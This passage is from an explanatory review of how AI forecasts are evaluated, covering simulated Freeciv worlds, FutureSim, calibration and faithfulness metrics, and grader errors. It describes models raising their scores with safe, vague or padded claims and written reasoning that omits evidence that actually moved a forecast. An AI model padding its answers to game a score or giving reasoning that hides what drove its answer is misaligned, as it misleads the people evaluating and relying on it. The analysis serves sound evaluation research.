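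The technology claim was safe because the Komi already had 10 technologies at turn 60, and the number can't fall in these games. Without this claim, the average would be 0.57, so the model improved its score by adding a sentence that gave the reader no new information.

The claims about cities and territory are practically the same forecast, since losing a war means losing both. If the Komi had avoided the war and kept their cities and land, the average for the four claims would have been 0.03 instead of 0.43. Counting the cities and territory claims as one gives a fairer average of 0.30 for the actual outcome, but one summary is still very little evidence about the model.

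Gambling can also improve a forecaster's score when claims share a cause, as it did with the questions that depended on the 2024 election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that sets the chance of heads for a series of flips at either two thirds or one third. The correct forecast for each flip is 50%, which has an average logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. A forecaster who always says 67% scores 0.64 on average if the hidden toss favours heads and 0.87 if it doesn't. A model takes the same kind of gamble when its whole summary assumes peace.

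How claims are grouped can also change the verdict on a real forecast. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares its first year with what happened. Progress was 58% to 66% as fast as the scenario had predicted when the graders averaged over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The graders preferred the category figures.

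Splitting a text into claims also discards the connections between them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes facts about two people named Dick Hanley, one an American football coach and the other a swimmer. Every fact is true of one of them, so a claim-by-claim check can rate the paragraph 100% accurate even though no one person fits the whole description.

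A reader may take the Komi summary as one story about a prosperous and secure civilization, but the whole story can be less likely than any single claim in it. If the claims about cities and territory are either both true or both false, and the other claims are independent, the chance that all four testable claims come true is only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 61%. A researcher who cares about the whole story should ask for its probability separately.

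### Easy claims

A model can look very well calibrated by avoiding anything difficult. If it fills its summaries with claims that have a 99% chance of being true, and assigns each one a probability of 99%, it will be right 99% of the time and have an expected Brier score of about 0.01. Another model that gives 60% on questions where 60% is the best possible forecast is equally well calibrated and may be far more useful, but its expected score is worse, at 0.24.

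A prediction can sound bold and still be likely to come true. Merrill and colleagues report that the treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of their Freeciv worlds, so predicting such a fall is fairly safe, even for a civilization that has grown richer at every reading. The prediction that the Komi will keep their cities sounds duller but is much less certain, because the number of cities declined in 35% to 48% of worlds.

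A summary can also score as more accurate because its claims are vague. Band and colleagues found that one version of their model wrote more accurate biographies than a model trained specifically for factual accuracy, and they attribute this to its less precise claims. In a sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, their final model was only 75% confident that he had been chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, but it was "certain" of the vaguer claim that he had profoundly influenced Formula 1 cars.

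*Core* (2024) is a method that counts only informative, non-repeated claims, to stop models from raising their factual-accuracy scores by stating the obvious or repeating themselves. With a simulation, researchers can measure how informative a forecast is by comparing it with the base rate. If 99% of civilizations keep their technologies, a 99% forecast that the Komi will keep theirs scores no better than the base rate and earns no credit.

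Base rates do not help with what the model leaves out. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to give a confidence for each claim in a long answer, which lets it withhold the doubtful ones. Leaving out doubtful claims makes sense in a biography, but in a forecast, a 30% chance of war may be the most important thing to report.

The simplest remedy is a fixed list of questions to be answered in every summary. The list for the Komi could cover their cities, gold, territory and technologies at turns 90, 150 and 210, and whether they will be at war. FBSim's templates could supply most of these questions. Researchers can treat a skipped question like any other missing answer.

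Giving the model a fixed list of questions makes the comparison fair, but it no longer tests whether the model can decide what matters. To test this too, researchers can hide the questions until the model has written its summary, then see how well someone can answer them from the summary.

### Scoring the reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues call a long text calibrated if someone who reads it and then answers related questions gives calibrated probabilities. For example, a doctor reads a model's clinical note and gives a probability for each possible diagnosis, and researchers score those probabilities. The researchers don't have to decide what counts as a claim in the text, and vague sentences improve the score only if they help the reader.

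They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to write text that does well on this test. The model first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model combined them into one paragraph with confidence statements. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer to a music question, the combined paragraph would express about 90% confidence in that band. Llama learned to imitate these combined paragraphs. Next, a program simulating a reader assigned probabilities to possible answers, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability on the correct one.

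Readers of the resulting text were considerably better calibrated than readers of text from a model trained only for accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers, with similar results, and on science questions unlike the trivia questions used in training. Band and colleagues did not use the logarithmic score for evaluation, because readers sometimes gave the correct answer zero probability, which would have made the penalty infinite.

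The questions had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for forecasts. A simulated game would be a good way to test this, because nobody already knows what the Komi did at turn 90. Band and colleagues had to tell their readers to ignore what they already knew about the answers. In a game, readers could forecast the treasury from the summary alone, and researchers could score the forecasts in the usual way.

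A reader who knows Freeciv may forecast quite well without any summary, so for comparison researchers should also score readers who receive only the base rates and readers who receive a summary of a different game. If the Komi summary helps no more than one about another civilization, its details are not useful for these questions.

*Predictive Credit* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for explanations of scientific experiments. One model wrote explanatory notes, and another forecast numerical results after reading them. The forecasting model's average error was 0.0826 with a plain description, 0.0831 with the matching note and 0.0820 with a note from another task. The matching notes gave no detectable advantage, though the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest benefit. Testing only whether the notes were correct or persuasive would not have measured whether they improved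 the forecasts.

Reader scores also depend on the reader, since a careless reader can misread a good summary and an expert can correct the errors in a bad one. Using the same readers for every model keeps the comparison fair, but the scores still apply only to readers like them.

### Agreement between words, numbers and repeated answers

A summary can contradict the numbers that come with it. For example, the model might write that the Komi treasury will "almost certainly" exceed 400 gold when its quantiles put the chance at about 67%, far below the 97% that the phrase stands for in the example above. Merrill and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a possible end to Brazil's hyperinflation and then forecast as if it would continue. Such conflicts are worth checking for, and a program can do so before the game is run. If the summary and the numbers disagree,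 researchers should score both, because some readers will rely on each.

They can also compare a claim with what the model writes when it answers the same question again. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measure how well the hedges in an answer match this variation:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

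Decisiveness is the probability that the wording conveys, and confidence is the share of the model's other answers that don't contradict the claim. If six of ten answers are consistent with a claim and the model calls it "certain", decisiveness is 1, confidence is 0.6 and faithfulness is 0.6. The overall score averages faithfulness within groups of similar confidence and then across the groups, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

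Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on trivia questions. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59. Eikema and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions, added hedges that matched how often the answers agreed, and trained the models on the result, which raised the scores to 0.71–0.79. They tested one model for side effects, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set.

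Faithful hedging in this sense doesn't guarantee calibration. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, "certain" faithfully describes its state. The training uses no correct answers, so nobody has to collect them, but it also can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

For forecasts, the measure has the same weakness as counting repeated yes-or-no answers. Ten summaries that all include "probably more than 400 gold" don't contradict one another, so the model's confidence would be measured as 100% and "probably" would count as too cautious. Researchers should instead compare the probabilities stated in the ten summaries. If they range from 40% to 95%, any single summary represents the model's forecast poorly.

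### Probing the model's internal state

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for information that a model has about its forecast but doesn't put into words. They recorded the internal activity of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast news events, while it reasoned. They trained a probe, a small additional program, to predict from this activity whether the final answer would be correct.

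The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Answers stated at 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44%. But the probe was no better than stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its better calibration on this model may therefore come mainly from having learned how often the model is right, and a simple correction to the stated confidence could provide the same benefit. In a separate mathematics test, corrected stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe for one of the two models.

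The evidence of unstated information is stronger in GLM-4.5-Air, which was not trained for this forecasting task. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe gave the right one higher confidence 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated probabilities. The advantage remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the written reasoning had already revealed a probability.

To test whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast, researchers removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompt and looked at the 460 cases in which the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. Some of these may be false alarms, because each forecast was an average of only three runs and could have moved by chance. The measure of change in the reasoning also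 relied on overlap in wording, so it can miss a small but important edit.

The model was much more likely to mention false evidence when it adopted what the evidence suggested. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the article's suggestion and mentioned the article on 81% of questions, and adopted the suggestion without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. Across both experiments, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases.

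The model seems to form much of its forecast before it starts reasoning. When a larger version had to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The reasons in a written summary may therefore be a poor guide to what produced the forecast. Researchers could test this in the Komi case by deleting the Uyghur collapse from the world report. If the forecast changes but the explanation doesn't, the explanation has left out something that affected the forecast.

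### How readers respond to explanations

People tend to trust a longer explanation more, even if it doesn't help them tell whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' normal explanations, people were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one about 60% of the time, little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

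The researchers then varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising right answers. People scored 54% on this with the long versions and 57% with the bare statements of uncertainty.

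Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording of the model's explanation happened to match its internal confidence in the answer. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, people didn't choose the correct answer more often themselves on the multiple-choice questions, because even when they rightly distrusted the model, they didn't know which answer to choose instead.

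A summary's length can matter when researchers score it by the forecasts people make after reading it. A 300-word summary of the Komi game may lead readers to more extreme forecasts than a 50-word one with the same information. A proper score will penalise the extra confidence if it is unjustified, but researchers need to compare versions of different lengths to tell whether length caused it.

### Errors by model graders

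Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model extract and grade the claims. Extraction can be quite reliable. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents a method called Claimify, and 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the source text. Claimify also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous in context, which might include "They will still have all their cities."

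A claim can follow from the text but leave out essential context. For example, "the treasury will probably exceed 400 gold" leaves out whose treasury it is and when this will happen. In *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025), missing context was the most common type of error in a fact-checking system, found in 27% of the samples that the researchers checked by hand. The model's explanation correctly identified the missing context in 63% of those cases, so a grader's comments are worth reading as well as its verdicts.

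Converting prose into a fixed form can lose much of its content. *Predictive Credit* tried to extract six fields from each of its 144 notes, but only 20 notes yielded all six. Scoring only those 20 would leave the other 124 untested.

Graders also make mistakes when they compare answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders on 97% of 336 short answers. Eikema and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly judged whether two answers contradicted each other in 92 of 100 pairs.

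A grader that is wrong only 8% of the time can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose 90% of the claims a model makes with 90% confidence are true, and the grader misjudges 8% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones. The grader will mark about 84% of the claims as true (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08), so the model will appear overconfident by six points.

Style can influence a grader too. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found signs that automatic scores respond to superficial features. It also tested whether adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" would raise the scores. Researchers can run the same check by adding a sentence with no content to some of the Komi summaries and grading them again.

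With a simulation, no model has to judge outcomes. The grader only has to turn each claim into a rule such as "Komi cities at turn 90 ≥ 19", and a program can look up the answer in the saved game. People can check a sample of these rules against the original sentences before the game runs, when nobody yet knows which reading would favour the forecasting model.

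## How well models have done in simulated worlds

Lee and colleagues selected nine models from 2025 for their main FBSim results: GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.1 did best with an average Brier score of 0.220, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with 0.313. Always answering 50%, without reading the report, would have scored 0.25, so GPT-5.1 was only modestly better than that and Gemini 2.5 Flash was worse.

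The models did best on the near future. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for turn 90. It rose to 0.287 for turn 210, which is worse than always answering 50%, and was 0.264 for turn 270. On numerical questions, the scaled CRPS rose at every step, from 0.134 for turn 90 to 0.639 for turn 270. On the scale Lee and colleagues use for treasuries, this is an increase from 268 to 1,278 gold.

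The models also rank differently on the two kinds of question. On the numerical questions, o3 had the best average score, at 0.283, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst, at 0.590.

Lee and colleagues ran about 30 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. The closest evidence for later models is the Freeciv benchmark by Li and colleagues, which uses different questions and scores.

### More capable models, worse long-range forecasts

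In *Is Capability a Liability?*, published in May 2026, Merrill and colleagues asked whether more capable models make better forecasts. They ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index and by forecast accuracy, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. This rank correlation is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better, −1 if it always forecasts worse, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

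| Test | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| FBSim, numerical questions, turn 90 | +0.67 |
| FBSim, numerical questions, turn 270 | −0.42 |
| FBSim, yes-or-no questions | +0.45 |
| Generated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a temporary drop | +0.61 |
| Straight-line growth with a permanent drop | +0.70 |

More capable models were clearly better at forecasting amounts 30 turns ahead, but tended to be worse at 210 turns. When more capable models do worse, researchers call it inverse scaling. Inverse scaling did not appear on the yes-or-no questions about the same games.

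The format of the questions does not explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues took the models' five quantiles for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, and calculated the probability each forecast gave of exceeding the median outcome. The correlation with capability was +0.50 when they scored these probabilities with the Brier score, and −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts with CRPS. As described earlier, the Brier score at a threshold near the middle misses errors in the p90.

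The pattern also varied by quantity. At turn 270, the correlation was −0.46 for treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for cities. It was positive for the number of technologies (+0.22), which cannot fall, and for overall score (+0.12), which rarely falls for long. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

Merrill and colleagues put the chance of such a neat split at 1 in 64 in their main text, but they explain in an appendix that this is too low because all six quantities come from the same games. When they left out treasury, the correlation for turn 270 weakened to −0.26, which could easily be chance. The FBSim result therefore depends heavily on treasury, the quantity that collapses most often.

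### Why faster growth matters

The cause is easier to see in the generated epidemics. After 60 days of rising case counts, a model that recognises exponential growth and continues it will forecast enormous numbers, while a model that misses the pattern will forecast lower ones. If cases then fall, the more capable model's forecast will be worse, even though it identified the trend correctly up to that point.

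A mistaken extrapolation produces a much smaller error when growth is linear than when it is exponential. Over 210 days, a series that gains 10 cases a day gains 2,100, while one that grows by 25% a day multiplies by more than 10²⁰. This explains why sudden drops alone, whether temporary or permanent, did not produce inverse scaling in the linear series.

Growth stopped in all the epidemics, so the result doesn't show how more capable models would do on a mixture that includes series where growth continues for longer.

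The numbers were unlabeled, so the result doesn't show that the models know too little about epidemics either. Merrill and colleagues also found inverse scaling in real series, and naming the subject helped more in some cases than in others.

### Two findings about the ends of the range

Lee and colleagues report that at the longest horizons about half of all treasuries ended below the p10 a model had stated, when only a tenth should have. Merrill and colleagues, however, find that more capable models were less accurate at the p90 over long horizons. As the horizon grew from turn 90 to turn 270, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the p90 fell from +0.78 to −0.57, while at the p10 it stayed fairly flat.

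These findings are compatible because one describes an error weak and strong models share, and the other describes how they differ. More capable models were no better or worse at allowing for a collapse. For the four quantities that can fall, the correlation between a model's capability and the share of outcomes below its p10 was +0.01.

The p90 results are harder to interpret. On average, only 61% of outcomes for these quantities at turn 270 fell below the p90, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90% (the correlation was +0.53), so they were better calibrated by this measure, but their pinball loss was worse.

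This can happen because coverage counts how many outcomes fall below the p90, while pinball loss also depends on how far below they fall. In an invented example, two models forecast the treasuries of ten civilizations. Five treasuries end at 200 gold and five at 1,500. Six of the civilizations had been growing fast, and three of those six end at 200.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
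| p10 | 300 in every game | 300 in every game |
| p90 | 1,000 in every game | 10,000 for the six that grew fast, 1,000 for the rest |
| Outcomes below p10 | 50% | 50% |
| Outcomes below p90 | 50% | 80% |
| Average pinball loss at p90 | 265 | 655 |

The stronger model has better coverage at the p90 but more than twice the loss. Raising a p90 that is too low reduces the loss if the increase is about the right size. The more capable models in FBSim therefore most likely raised their p90 far too much in some games and left it too low in others. Scaling every p90 by the same factor would not fix this.

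The more capable models also gave wider ranges overall, with a correlation of +0.73 between capability and the distance from p10 to p90. At long horizons, they erred by widening their ranges to allow for further growth but not for a collapse, rather than by claiming too much precision.

### Model size and further training

The index compares models that differ in many ways at once, including size, age, training data and developer. To isolate the effects of size and further training, Merrill and colleagues tested four versions of Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. Two had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and two had 405 billion. At each size, they tested a base model, trained only to continue text, and an "instruct" model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and behave safely.

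All four continued the same 100 new epidemic series and 100 series with straight-line growth and no drop. The table shows CRPS for 210 days ahead, where lower is better. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest results.

| Version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight line, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
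| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Larger size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them worst. At 70 billion parameters, further training hardly changed the median error, but it made the error at least ten times as large in 41% of the series. At 405 billion, it raised the median error and made the error at least ten times as large in 63% of the series. For forecasts 16 days ahead, further training did not increase the error tenfold in any epidemic series at either size. The straight-line forecasts were about equally good for all four versions.

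The trimmed means are so large because a few dozen series continued to grow exponentially for 210 days. A forecast on the order of 10¹⁶ cases a day is impossible, since the populations in these epidemics have at most a million people. The medians better represent a typical forecast. By that measure too, the 70B base model did best and the 405B instruct model did worst.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, because the base and instruct versions of each size started from the same model. But it doesn't show which part of the further training caused the decline. Meta combines several kinds, including learning from human preferences, safety training and practice with particular answer formats, and doesn't release the intermediate models.

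The method also differed from the main FBSim test in that all four versions continued the numbers instead of stating quantiles. An instruct model might continue a row of numbers badly for reasons that wouldn't affect the quantiles it states when asked. The comparison covers only two sizes of one model family, and newer training methods may have different effects.

### How firm the FBSim correlation is

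Merrill and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.72 to −0.02 for the correlation at turn 270, which only just excludes zero. They calculated it by resampling the models while keeping the questions fixed, so it reflects only the uncertainty that comes from which models they tested. All the questions come from the same 11 worlds, and the interval doesn't account for the chance that a few unusual wars shifted the result.

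The result holds up well when the set of models changes. Many of the 28 models are closely related, and two are the same Mistral model under different names. When Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the correlation strengthened to −0.68. They also picked one model per family at random 10,000 times, and the correlation was negative every time. Among OpenAI's ten models alone, it was −0.80 for treasury, territory, population and cities, so a difference between companies is unlikely to be the cause.

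Reasoning settings don't seem to be the cause either. Among the 11 models that reasoned at their default setting during the FBSim test, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56. With so few models, this is not quite statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that letting models reason removes the problem.

Capability is harder to separate from other changes over time, because models with higher scores on the index are usually newer and have had different training. The Llama comparison helps with this, but it used epidemics instead of games. The same three researchers wrote both FBSim papers, and no independent group has yet repeated the finding on new Freeciv worlds with the same scoring.

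### Later models in another Freeciv benchmark

The closest independent test suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues tested eleven models from a later generation, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, on numerical questions about outcomes 60 to 300 turns ahead. The rank correlation between the models' results and their scores on a different capability index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, was +0.84 in the standard worlds, +0.92 in worlds with more varied rules, and +0.67 when the models saw only what one civilization could see.

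The scoring may explain much of the contrast, because Li and colleagues score treasuries and populations in logarithms. In the invented example above, the stronger model's loss at the p90 is about 2.5 times the weaker model's when measured in gold, but only 6% larger in logarithms. Li and colleagues also cap how badly a model can do in any one world, so a few enormous forecasts can't determine its average.

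The difference could also have other causes. The later models may extrapolate more sensibly, and the forecasters in this benchmark see several stages of a game that is often well past turn 60. The eleven models also include some fairly weak models, which makes any benefit from capability easier to detect. Rescoring the FBSim forecasts in logarithms, or Li and colleagues' forecasts in gold, would show how much of the difference comes from the formula.

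Even the best of these models fell well short of what seems possible. In the standard worlds, GLM-5.3 removed 37% of the error in a forecast that extends the recent trend, Kimi K3 34%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. Judging from the saved games, a forecaster who knew the complete saved state would remove about 68%.

On yes-or-no questions, Kimi K3 improved most on the base rates, lowering the Brier score by 0.025 out of a possible 0.11 or so. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse than the base rates it had been given.

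Some of the shortfall comes from the model not knowing the game. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a Freeciv manual and tools for calculation, its error was 37% lower than the trend's, compared with 27% lower without them. Its yes-or-no forecasts did not improve.

They also tested GPT-6 Astra on a small set of 60 saved moments. It scored about 37 overall on a scale where 100 is their estimate of the best achievable result, the highest score of any model working without the manual. The overall score also covers inferring hidden traits and predicting the effects of edits, so it doesn't measure forecasting alone.

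### Forecasts after a change to the game

In FBSim's two intervention pilots, all nine selected models made better forecasts of the edited game when they were told about the edit. The average gain ranged across models from 0.029 to 0.057 for the switch to a republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the extra 500 gold.

In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't one of the nine models, being told about the republic seemed to make the forecasts much worse. The model's Brier score was 0.169 with no condition in the question, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the republic as the condition.

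The gains and the Opus 4.5 scores may measure different things. Suppose a model gives the Komi a 20% chance of having 16 technologies by turn 120, and raises this to 40% when told they have become a republic. They reach 16 in the edited game but not in the unedited one.

| Forecast | Game used for scoring | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, not told of the republic | Unedited | 0.04 |
| 20%, not told of the republic | Edited | 0.64 |
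| 40%, told of the republic | Edited | 0.36 |

The information improved the score by 0.28. This gain is the difference between the last two rows, whose forecasts are both scored against the edited game. The score in the last row is 0.32 worse than in the first, mostly because those two forecasts are scored against different games.

Lee and colleagues do not say which game supplied the outcomes for the three Opus 4.5 scores. If the 0.169 comes from the unedited game and the 0.360 from the edited one, the rise may only mean that the edited game was harder to forecast, and the model might not have changed its forecasts at all. If all three scores come from the same edited game, the information made Opus 4.5's forecasts much worse, unlike those of the nine other models.

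Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". Adding an empty condition barely changed the score, which supports part of this conclusion. But the jump to 0.360 is good evidence of a response only if the outcomes were the same in each case. They describe the pilots as demonstrations, and the small gains are best read that way too.

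Li and colleagues ran a much larger test, with eleven types of edit. For each one, they compared the change in a model's forecast with the difference between the edited and unedited games. A model scores 1 if it predicts every change exactly and 0 if it always predicts no change. For example, if an edit raises a treasury by 500 gold and the model predicts a rise of 1,200, its error is 700 and its score is 1 − 700/500, or −0.4.

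In the standard worlds, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b, which means they would have done better to ignore the edits. Ten of the eleven got the direction of the change right more than half the time, with Opus 5 best at 65%. But the models often got the size wrong. Even when they got the direction right, they predicted more than twice the actual change in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model.

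Much of this movement seems to have had little to do with the content of the edits, because the forecasts moved almost as much after placebo edits, which should have had almost no effect. On Li and colleagues' common scale, GLM-5.3 changed its forecasts by an average of 0.13 after real edits and 0.12 after placebos. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.07 and 0.06.

Li and colleagues interpret this as overreaction. Ordinary variation between a model's answers may also contribute, since two separate forecasts can differ even if the edit has no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol with the manual and tools made the edited and unedited forecasts together. It hardly changed its forecasts after placebos and scored +0.13, slightly better than predicting no change. But it also had more information about the game, so this result doesn't settle which explanation matters more. Averaging several forecasts of each game before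 comparing them would help separate the two.

### FutureSim: updating forecasts as news arrives

Models in FBSim make all their forecasts at turn 60, but in practice forecasters usually keep revising their predictions as they learn more. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of forecasting by replaying real news to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps on their own. Only the calendar is artificial. Because the events are real, researchers can't rerun them to get different outcomes.

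The agents start on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions about events up to 28 March 2026, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. All the events happen after the agents' training data end. Each day, the agents can search a collection of news articles, but not the live web, and revise their forecasts before moving to the next day. The collection starts with about 7.1 million articles and grows by another 244,000 over the three months. When a question is settled, the agents see the answer and their score.

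The questions have no list of options, so an agent has to think of the possible answers itself. It can name up to five and give each a probability, and the probabilities can add up to less than 100%. The score simplifies to:

score = 2 × (probability of the right answer) − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities)

A certain and correct answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong answer scores −1. On their project page, Goel and colleagues show one of GPT 5.5's forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister, which gave Balendra Shah 34% and four other people 18%, 12%, 8% and 5%. Shah became prime minister, so this forecast scored 0.51. If someone not on the list had won, it would have scored −0.17.

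The best agent was GPT 5.5. By the end, the answer it gave the highest probability was right for about 25% of the questions. It was also the only agent with a positive score on the first day. The three agents based on open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, had negative scores in their usual software, so they would have done better by making no forecasts.

An agent can be wrong most of the time and still score above zero. If it gives one answer per question, always with probability *p*, and is right in a share *a* of cases, its average score is 2*ap* − *p*², which is negative only when *p* is more than twice *a*. An agent that is right 20% of the time scores 0.04 if it assigns each answer a probability of 20%, and −0.05 if it assigns 50%. The conference abstract of *FutureSim* describes many of the agents as worse calibrated than a constant predictor, which is reasonable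 because a calibrated agent would expect a score above zero however rarely it was right.

GPT 5.5 was overconfident too, despite its positive score. It gave 27.4% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 50%, and 9.1% a probability of at least 75%. Even a calibrated forecaster has some confident misses, so these should be compared with the number of right answers it gave with similar confidence.

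The published figures allow a rough check of GPT 5.5's calibration. The model got about 248 of the 330 questions wrong. It gave about 23 of those wrong answers a probability of at least 75%, and about 45 a probability between 50% and 75%. A calibrated forecaster should have at least three right answers for every wrong one in the higher group, and at least one for every wrong one in the lower group. That would require about 113 right answers, but GPT 5.5 had only about 82 in total.

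GLM 5.1 was more cautious, assigning a probability of 50% or more to only 3.7% of its wrong answers. It still did poorly, partly because it revised its forecasts less often than any other agent. Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts for only 37% of the questions.

The agents' scores depended considerably on their software. Goel and colleagues built a version with organised notes, reminders of how much space for text remained, and a suggested forecasting routine. With this version, the agents that had scored below zero finished above zero. The negative scores therefore reflect the setup as well as the model, and better tools might improve the results further.

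Two experiments show that the agents did not make full use of new information. In one, every agent began with the poor initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus. Most improved on these, but none reached a score of zero, even though they could see that their scores were negative. Some had done much better when they began with their own forecasts, so they had apparently stayed too close to the ones they were given.

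In the other experiment, GPT 5.5 answered each question separately, one day before it was settled, with access to all the news up to then. It was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it had followed the same questions for three months. When it received no new articles after the first day, it was right only 17.9% of the time, so following the news did help. Sticking to its earlier forecasts may be only part of the reason it did worse over three months, because it also had to handle hundreds of questions at once.

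The low accuracy partly reflects how Goel and colleagues chose the questions. They began with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles and removed questions that models could already answer confidently from news up to June 2025. They also removed questions that models could not answer even with full web access in April 2026, since the recorded answers might have been wrong. For 229 of the remaining 330 questions, none of the four best models in the improved software gave the correct answer. An accuracy of 25% on these questions is hard to compare with results on yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time.

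## Whether the results hold for real forecasts

To forecast the Komi treasury, a model has to read figures from a table, estimate how long a trend will last, account for a war and express its uncertainty in numbers. Forecasting inflation involves much the same steps with different tables, which is the main reason to expect skill at one task to carry over to the other. Lee and colleagues add that a simulated world keeps the structure of a real forecasting problem: forecasters see only part of the situation, the parties react to one another, and early events shape later ones.

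Lee and colleagues warn that skill measured in FBSim may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. Freeciv's computer players follow a script under fixed rules, while a real government can change its tactics or its laws, sometimes because it has read a forecast. FBSim also gives the model all its information about the Komi in one report, so it doesn't test whether the model can find relevant news or recognise an unreliable source.

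Both arguments are plausible. One way to weigh them is to check whether the models that forecast games well also forecast real events well.

### Comparing scores on games and real events

ForecastBench, the real-world benchmark FBSim is named after, has two types of question. Epoch AI describes them as "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and "dataset" questions, which a program generates from databases of things like share prices and armed conflict. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' Brier scores on FBSim's yes-or-no questions with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. They also compared 31 models' FBSim scores with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the table, a positive rank correlation means that models with better FBSim scores also tended to do better on the other measure.

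| Turn asked about | Correlation with ForecastBench | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| 120 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| 150 | +0.33 | +0.42 |
| 180 | +0.24 | +0.34 |
| 210 | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| 240 | +0.36 | +0.46 |
| 270 | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| All | +0.43 | +0.48 |

The correlations with ForecastBench for turns 150, 180 and 210 are not statistically significant. The correlation is lowest for turn 210, where the nine selected models also had their worst average score. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.68, so some of the variation between horizons may be due to chance.

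General ability could explain much of the overall link. Across the 23 models that have both scores, ForecastBench correlates with the capability index at 0.68. If general ability were the only thing connecting the two benchmarks, their scores would still correlate at about 0.48 × 0.68, or 0.33. Controlling for the capability index with a partial correlation reduces the overall correlation from 0.43 to about 0.16, and the turn 90 correlation from 0.63 to about 0.35. These figures are rough because the sets of models differ slightly, but they suggest that most of the overall agreement reflects general ability, while agreement at the shortest horizon also reflects something more specific to forecasting.

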